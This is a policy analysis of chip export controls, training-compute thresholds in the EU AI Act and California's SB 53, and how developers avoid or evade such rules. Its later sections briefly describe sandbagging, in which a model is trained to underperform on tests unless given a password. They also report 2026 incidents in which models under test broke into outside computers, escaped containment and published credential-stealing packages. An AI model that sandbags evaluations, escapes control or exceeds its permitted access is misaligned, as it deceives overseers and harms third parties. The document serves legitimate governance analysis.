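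BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the government had never enforced.

The threshold for "a large amount" is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s or H200s at about 15,800 per chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, which 760 such chips could supply in about five months. The threshold would therefore slow a developer that wanted to repeat a leading training run of 2024, and it would constrain a larger run much more.

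BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing one large cluster into several sites. Even so, on the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster was advising operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also urges the industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

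BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so enforcing the exemption requires knowing what software a data centre is running. BIS relies mainly on exporters for such facts. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not supply this information, exporters must resolve any doubts before shipping. This resembles third-party reporting, except that the exporter earns money from the sale it is supposed to question.

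The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies abroad has been unlawful since October 2023, because that year's rule covered chips sent to another country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier guidance, and with BIS's support for a Remote Access Security Act that would have given it authority over remote use. If a court accepts BIS's reading, companies that rented chips openly on their lawyers' advice broke the rule, but they did not evade it in the ordinary sense.

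### Did the controls fail?

Nvidia had a chip it could legally sell in China within months of each of the first two rules, and for a time that chip was hardly worse than the original. DeepSeek trained V3, which competed with leading American models, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chips out of China also helped Chinese chipmakers by leaving them the market. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 gives his argument some support, since it suggests the government would accept fewer good chips now to build up its own suppliers.

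On the other reading, each round of controls left Chinese developers with less computing power. The H800 had slower links, which DeepSeek's engineers had to work around with custom software, and the H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing performance. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. When BIS restricted remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives may exaggerate the harm from rules they dislike, but their complaints suggest that the controls had some effect.

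The revenue at stake also suggests that renting mattered. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have totalled less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia replied that other customers would take the chips, so the forecast is a better guide to the size of the affected trade than to Nvidia's losses.

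The evidence from Chinese models is harder to interpret. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The researchers took these patterns as signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. But a developer could have rented Blackwell chips in another country when that seemed lawful, so even if the researchers are right, their result would not show that anyone smuggled chips.

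Both readings are partly right because they concern different effects. The rules of 2022 and 2023 quickly became less effective at limiting particular products, but the controls still hindered Chinese AI development, probably by a large amount after the H800 went off sale. Nobody can say how large without knowing how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Political decisions may have mattered more than smuggling. The United States had approved the sale of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which were more than four times the think tank's middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024.

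### Proposals to verify where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would deal with resale by making chips easier to locate. Chipmakers would have to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a security mechanism on exported chips.

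The strictest method estimates a chip's distance from the time it takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, more than 2,500 kilometres from Singapore, cannot reply to a Singapore server that fast. Its owner can delay the reply, but that can only make the chip seem farther away.

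The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, the dispute shows that a firm can have private information even about whether a rule is workable. Companies that develop location technology support the bill but would profit from it.

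Critics also worry that a chip that reports its position could give attackers a way in, and that foreign buyers might distrust it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues instead that the bill is too weak. It would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections in place of location signals, and Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound for any inspection. The bill would also permit a statement from the company itself, which would leave the regulator relying on the party it wants to check.

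Even accurate location data would not show who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check while a company in Shenzhen trained a model on it, so the bill complements the remote-access rule but cannot replace it.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Two other bills were to go with it, one giving Congress more oversight of chip exports and the other pressing allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

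## Laws that apply above a threshold of training compute

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 impose extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a fixed amount of computation. That amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

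Under both laws the developer counts these operations itself, with no official measurement, so it is the first to decide whether the extra duties apply to it.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Legislators wanted to cover models that might help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, but they had no agreed way to measure that danger, so they used training compute as a rough substitute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traces the appeal of this measure to scaling laws. Researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers put more compute and data into pretraining, the long first stage of training. More compute therefore usually meant a more capable model. It also required thousands of scarce chips, which only a few rich companies could afford, so regulators could concentrate on those companies.

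Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. They would still use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute does not show how widely people use a model, and text, image and video models need very different amounts.

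### Working out the total

For many language models the estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take a model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 8 trillion tokens:

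6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 4% below the EU threshold. If the developer trains the model for 5% longer, on another 400 billion tokens, the total becomes 1.008 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged a third of that speed. The first formula gives nearly the same answer from V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens and the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token. By these estimates, V3 competed with leading American models with about a third of the training compute set by the EU threshold.

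The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, as long as the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could honestly report 9.6 × 10^24 if it thought the true figure was between 6.7 × 10^24 and 12.5 × 10^24, a margin much wider than the 4% gap in the example. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose assumptions that gave a low total, much as German banks may have done with default probabilities, although the Commission expects it to document those assumptions.

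### What the Commission counts

The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and it says the list of exclusions may change.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer then discards | Yes |
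| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

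Leaving out safety tests is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested more would move closer to the threshold. The exclusion of parent models is more doubtful. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can pass on much of the stronger model's ability with little compute. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP training a parent model with 500 billion parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP. Training a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these, takes another 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's official total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, although its parent was trained with ten times the threshold.

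The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, but it is less clear what a provider should count if an AI system ran the experiments and drew the lessons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a small model should count as crossing the threshold if a larger, regulated model discovered the design that made it so efficient. They say that such questions can be answered, but that regulators would have to write precise answers while training methods keep changing.

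### Who checks the figure

Providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its estimate and explaining how it reached it. Other providers do not have to notify the Commission, but they should keep tracking their compute use.

The Commission gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

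Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. They cite a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools but lets each employer judge whether its tool is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them.

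Cloud companies could provide an independent check on compute, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. That would resemble the reports that Danish banks send to the tax authority. But a cloud company cannot easily see whether its customer spent the time on one large model or several small ones, and some of the largest developers own their data centres.

### How technical change weakens a fixed threshold

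A threshold can lose its effect even if every developer reports honestly, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). Developers could then match a model that is just above California's threshold today with a tenth of the threshold compute.

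Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14), a gain of nearly threefold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the gain was about fourfold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough |
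|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, central | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 |

At the slow end, a legislature might have time to revise the law before the threshold was badly out of date, but probably not at the fast end.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, has also weakened the link between compute and capability. OpenAI used it heavily for o1, which reasons at length before answering. It introduced o1 in September 2024 and released a much smaller version, o1-mini, at the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and they think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Commission includes reinforcement learning when it counts training compute, but one operation spent on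 it may add more capability than one spent on pretraining.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was released about five months later and was more capable. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore probably have ranked the less capable one higher. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more from extra training of a smaller model than it would have from a larger pretraining run. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to using more compute, so the case does not show that compute no longer matters.

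Models such as o1 also do better when they have longer to reason, and neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. Generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning first takes a hundred times as much and may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's training total. Many copies of a small model working together raise the same problem.

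Caputo feared that these changes would make laws based on pretraining ineffective just as new methods made AI more dangerous. He wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs, and he acknowledged disagreement about whether the trend had ended. His argument does not depend on the trend having ended, because a threshold becomes less reliable as soon as other methods contribute a large share of a model's ability.

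A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, because ordinary models cross it as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission may then have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier while missing efficient ones below the threshold.

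### Staying below the threshold on purpose

A developer might also choose a model's size to avoid the law, which would be avoidance rather than evasion if the developer reported its compute honestly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, but they give no example, and there appears to be no public evidence that any developer has done it. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to score just under two limits on chip performance, but this shows only that firms in this industry will design products to stay under a limit when the gain is large enough.

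A developer's incentive to keep a training run below the EU threshold depends on how far above it the run would otherwise go. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would barely affect the model, so the avoidance cost A from the first section is close to zero. A developer that planned to use 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by nine tenths to stay below the threshold, and would fall behind its competitors. Mid-sized developers are therefore more likely than the leaders to size their runs to avoid the threshold. California's threshold is closer to the leaders' totals, but a company that has trained one model above it remains a "frontier developer" when it trains a smaller one.

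The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody does this. Economists detect this kind of avoidance in tax data by looking for bunching, an unusual number of taxpayers just below a threshold. The same test on AI models would need accurate compute figures, which leading developers mostly keep secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. Outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP from 10.4 × 10^24.

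It is harder for a single company to stay below the threshold by splitting the work. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins, including work others do on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model. Merging the parameters of several smaller models does not avoid the threshold either, because the compute used for each of them counts toward the total.

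Two independent companies may find it easier to avoid the notification requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another later adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 28% as much. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission. This would depend on whether the second company was really acting on its own behalf. The one-third rule usefully spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, and there is no sign that anyone has used it this way.

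### Designation and updating

A dangerous model may fall below the compute threshold, so the EU Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can consider factors such as benchmark results, training data size and the number of business users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe, because the risk that the safeguards address still has to be managed.

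Designation makes it less attractive to keep a model just below the threshold, since a developer that stops at 9.6 × 10^24 operations may come under the extra duties anyway. But those duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so the developer still avoids them until then. A provider that crosses the threshold and conceals it is subject to the duties from the moment it crosses, and risks a fine. Designation also requires the Commission to notice the model and build a case, with few staff. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work that the Commission put off that year.

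The same note made a review of the compute threshold a priority. Article 51 of the Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, which it can do by a delegated act, without a new law. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had been asking for one. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

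Updating the threshold is also political. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Raising the threshold would spare the regulator from overseeing models that have fallen behind, but it would also exempt more small, efficient models. Lowering it would cover these models but also many harmless ones. Changing the number cannot solve both problems, so Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace training compute as the measure. That power would make the rules less predictable, as broad anti-avoidance standards do in tax.

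### Triggers based on capability

A law could target dangerous abilities directly, by applying to any model that passes a test for, say, finding serious software flaws. An outside body could repeat such a test, but it cannot easily work out how much compute a developer used. The law would also still apply if developers found a new way to reach the same ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as a badly drafted reporting duty does. A regulator could require everyone to run the tests, but it would then need another rule to define who that covers. Some dangers may also arise during training, before anyone can measure them reliably, and researchers disagree about which test results should cause alarm. A capability trigger probably works better as a second step, for models that the regulator has already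 identified by compute or some other measure that is easy to apply.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Banks and insurers in the United States already have duties that depend on the firm's type and size, partly because their products change too fast for a law to list them.

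If the trigger were a company's spending, regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A company above the threshold would have duties for all its models, whatever their size, and for risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. The law would also need less updating, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology. Auditors and tax authorities already examine records of spending for other purposes. If a company told the AI regulator that it did little research but claimed tax relief for a large amount, it would have to explain the difference.

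A developer could try to split its spending between several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that an artificial split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for separate subsidiaries, but less so for a conglomerate that must decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as AI research, because it has more room to choose a figure that suits it.

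The other objection is that small companies can build powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek and warn that general measures of company size could miss firms like it while covering large companies that are merely trying out AI. A threshold that counts only AI spending would exclude those large companies but could still miss firms like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer.

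They also describe a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 is close to this, but reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test protects small companies, but a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything would also escape those duties, however much it spent on training.

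## The EU AI Act and the limits of its scope

The EU's compute threshold matters only for models that the AI Act covers. European legislators based the Act on product-safety law, which takes effect when a company puts a product on the market. A developer that uses its most capable model only internally can therefore argue that the Act does not apply to it. This argument became important in the summer of 2026, after models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

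### Duties for general-purpose models

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- to evaluate the model, partly by attacking it in tests to find weaknesses
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause
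- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules
- to protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

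Article 55 is more a standard than a rule, because it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, adds detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories to the safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework, a general description of how they manage risk. When they put a model on the market, they send the AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results.

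*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that each signatory defines its own risk levels and decides which risks are acceptable. Banks had less freedom under Basel II, where a formula in the regulations turned their estimates into a capital requirement.

### Possible ways around the Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) search the Act for weak points, as a security tester searches software. They use Katz's word "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion, and sort it into three tiers. A firm can try to leave the Act's scope, fit within one of its exemptions, or place itself in a category with lighter duties.

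A developer might escape part of the Act by training its model outside the EU. Suppose it copies millions of European books in a country whose copyright law allows this, then sells access to the model in France. The Act requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law applies to copying done abroad is unsettled. The developer could argue that its policy did not have to forbid the copying. This would be risky, because the Act's preamble states that the duty applies wherever the training took place. Courts use the preamble to interpret the Act, although it is not binding by itself.

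The exemption for open-source models frees a provider from some documentation duties if it publishes the model's parameters, design and usage information under a free licence. A developer could qualify while giving the public very little, by publishing a model so large that few outsiders can afford to run it, or by leaving out the safety filters that a European business would need. But the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer could use it only for its other models.

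A developer could try to stay out of the systemic-risk category by publishing only its model's weaker benchmark results, since the Commission can take test results into account. If a model matches the leaders on 12 of 20 tests and the developer publishes only the eight on which it trails, the model looks ordinary. Yew and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a developer trains a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. They compare this to the Volkswagen software that reduced emissions only during tests. Sandbagging looks more like evasion than avoision, because the Volkswagen software was illegal and a developer that gave the Commission sandbagged results would be supplying misleading information, for which the Act allows fines.

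A firm might also choose between the rules for models and the rules for systems. An AI system intended for schools usually counts as high-risk, and its provider has heavier duties than the provider of even the riskiest general-purpose model. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could present such a product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education.

All of these are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, so they rely mostly on analogies. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the definition did not cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. These cases show that people exploit legal definitions when they benefit from it, but they don't establish that AI developers would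 benefit enough to do the same. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. For the leading developers, delay and disclosure are probably a greater burden than the paperwork. Yew and colleagues also accept that courts may close some of these routes, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

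### Models used only inside the company

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, without releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper explain that internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies automated AI research as one of the most consequential internal uses.

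The argument that the Act does not cover models kept inside a company starts from the Act's wording. The Act applies to a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of business. A company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

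Recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that models used only internally are generally outside the Act.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, argues that companies cannot assume this. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, offers a legal route to the same conclusion, which Kwon and Casper also follow:

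1. The Act covers AI systems as well as models. A system is a model together with the tools and interface that make it usable.
2. A company can bring a system under the Act by "putting it into service", and the definition of that phrase includes supplying the system for the company's own use.
3. An internal coding agent is a system, because the company has connected a model to its files and tools.
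4. Under another part of Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.

On this reading, the two exclusions are narrow. Article 2(8) exempts work done before a system enters service, but not the system's use after that. Article 2(6) might exempt a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but it would not exempt one that helps build the company's next product, because that purpose is commercial.

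Both sides can cite Recital 97, and much depends on the word "essential". If an internal model writes most of the code for a chatbot the company sells, it is hard to call the model inessential to the chatbot. A model that only sorts staff email is easier to exclude. The broad reading therefore seems better for models that do substantial development work.

Even the broad reading has a geographical limit, because the company must put the system into service in the EU. A company whose engineers in San Francisco use an internal model on American servers does not clearly do so. The Act also applies when people in the EU use the output of a foreign system, and code from an internal model may end up in a product on sale there. No court has decided whether that is enough to bring the model under the Act.

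Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, legal experts doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. The testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission, but a company that meant to keep its model in a sealed environment did not intend to run such a test. If the Act applies only after a model has escaped, as the official suggests, it also gives the developer no clear duty to prevent the escape.

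### What the AI Office can learn about internal models

Unclear scope is the first of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in the rules on internal deployment. The second is that the rules rely on assessments made at particular moments, while an internal model can change every week. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the model is safe, and the signatory judges what is material.

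Suppose a company treats an update as immaterial if it raises the model's score on a hacking test by less than 5%. Ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% without triggering a new assessment. The Code lists extra tools and more computing power at the time of use as examples of changes that may matter, so a careful signatory would probably reassess sooner. The AI Office would have difficulty detecting one that did not.

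Information asymmetry is the third gap. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives the signatory's general framework and any reports of serious incidents. It can request more, but only if it knows that the model exists and what to ask.

Kwon and Casper consider tying the duties to how a model is used, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would follow the risk fairly closely, but the regulator would depend on the company's description of that use. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

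The duty to report incidents is also less certain than it looks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from a legal research organisation, traces the problem to a definition that legislators wrote for AI systems and never adapted to models. An incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
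- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A model that breaks into a company's servers may cause none of these harms, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

OpenAI reported its models' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other. No authority has found that OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident, so not reporting it may have been lawful. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether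 it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The Hugging Face attack was easier to bring under the Act because it involved a model that OpenAI released that month, although an internal model played the larger role. Under the narrow reading, a company might not have to report a similar attack involving only internal models.

### How developers have responded

The Commission's first list, in August 2025, named 26 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

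The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code, so refusing to sign is not avoidance. The Commission offers signatories "increased trust" and plans to focus on whether they keep to the Code. Signing restricts developers less than it might seem to, because the Code lets them set their own risk levels.

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Meta's 2024 licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images similarly gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. Meta's main complaint at the time was about data-protection law. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so neither case shows that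 the AI Act itself keeps products away.

Withholding a product from the EU is usually honest adaptation. Europeans lose the product but also avoid most of its risks. Cyberattacks are an exception, because a model never sold in Europe can still break into a European company's computers.

Companies have also tried to change the law. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

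### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The postponement became law in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect shortly before the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI used in areas such as hiring and education will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

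Political change eroded the rules in this case, and they lost their effect for more than a year without any firm having to avoid them. Lobbying was one cause. Another was that the technical standards were running late, and the Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply until European standards bodies had finished them.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, although the company heads had also asked for that. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. An older concession remains for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Dipshan, *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*).

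The amendments also made the Act stricter in one respect. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall, which could cost a provider more than the fine if much of its revenue came from Europe.

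The AI Office also has new ways to learn of breaches. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies can report faults in a released model, but only the developer's employees are likely to know about an internal model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office.

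The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, though a request is not itself an accusation.

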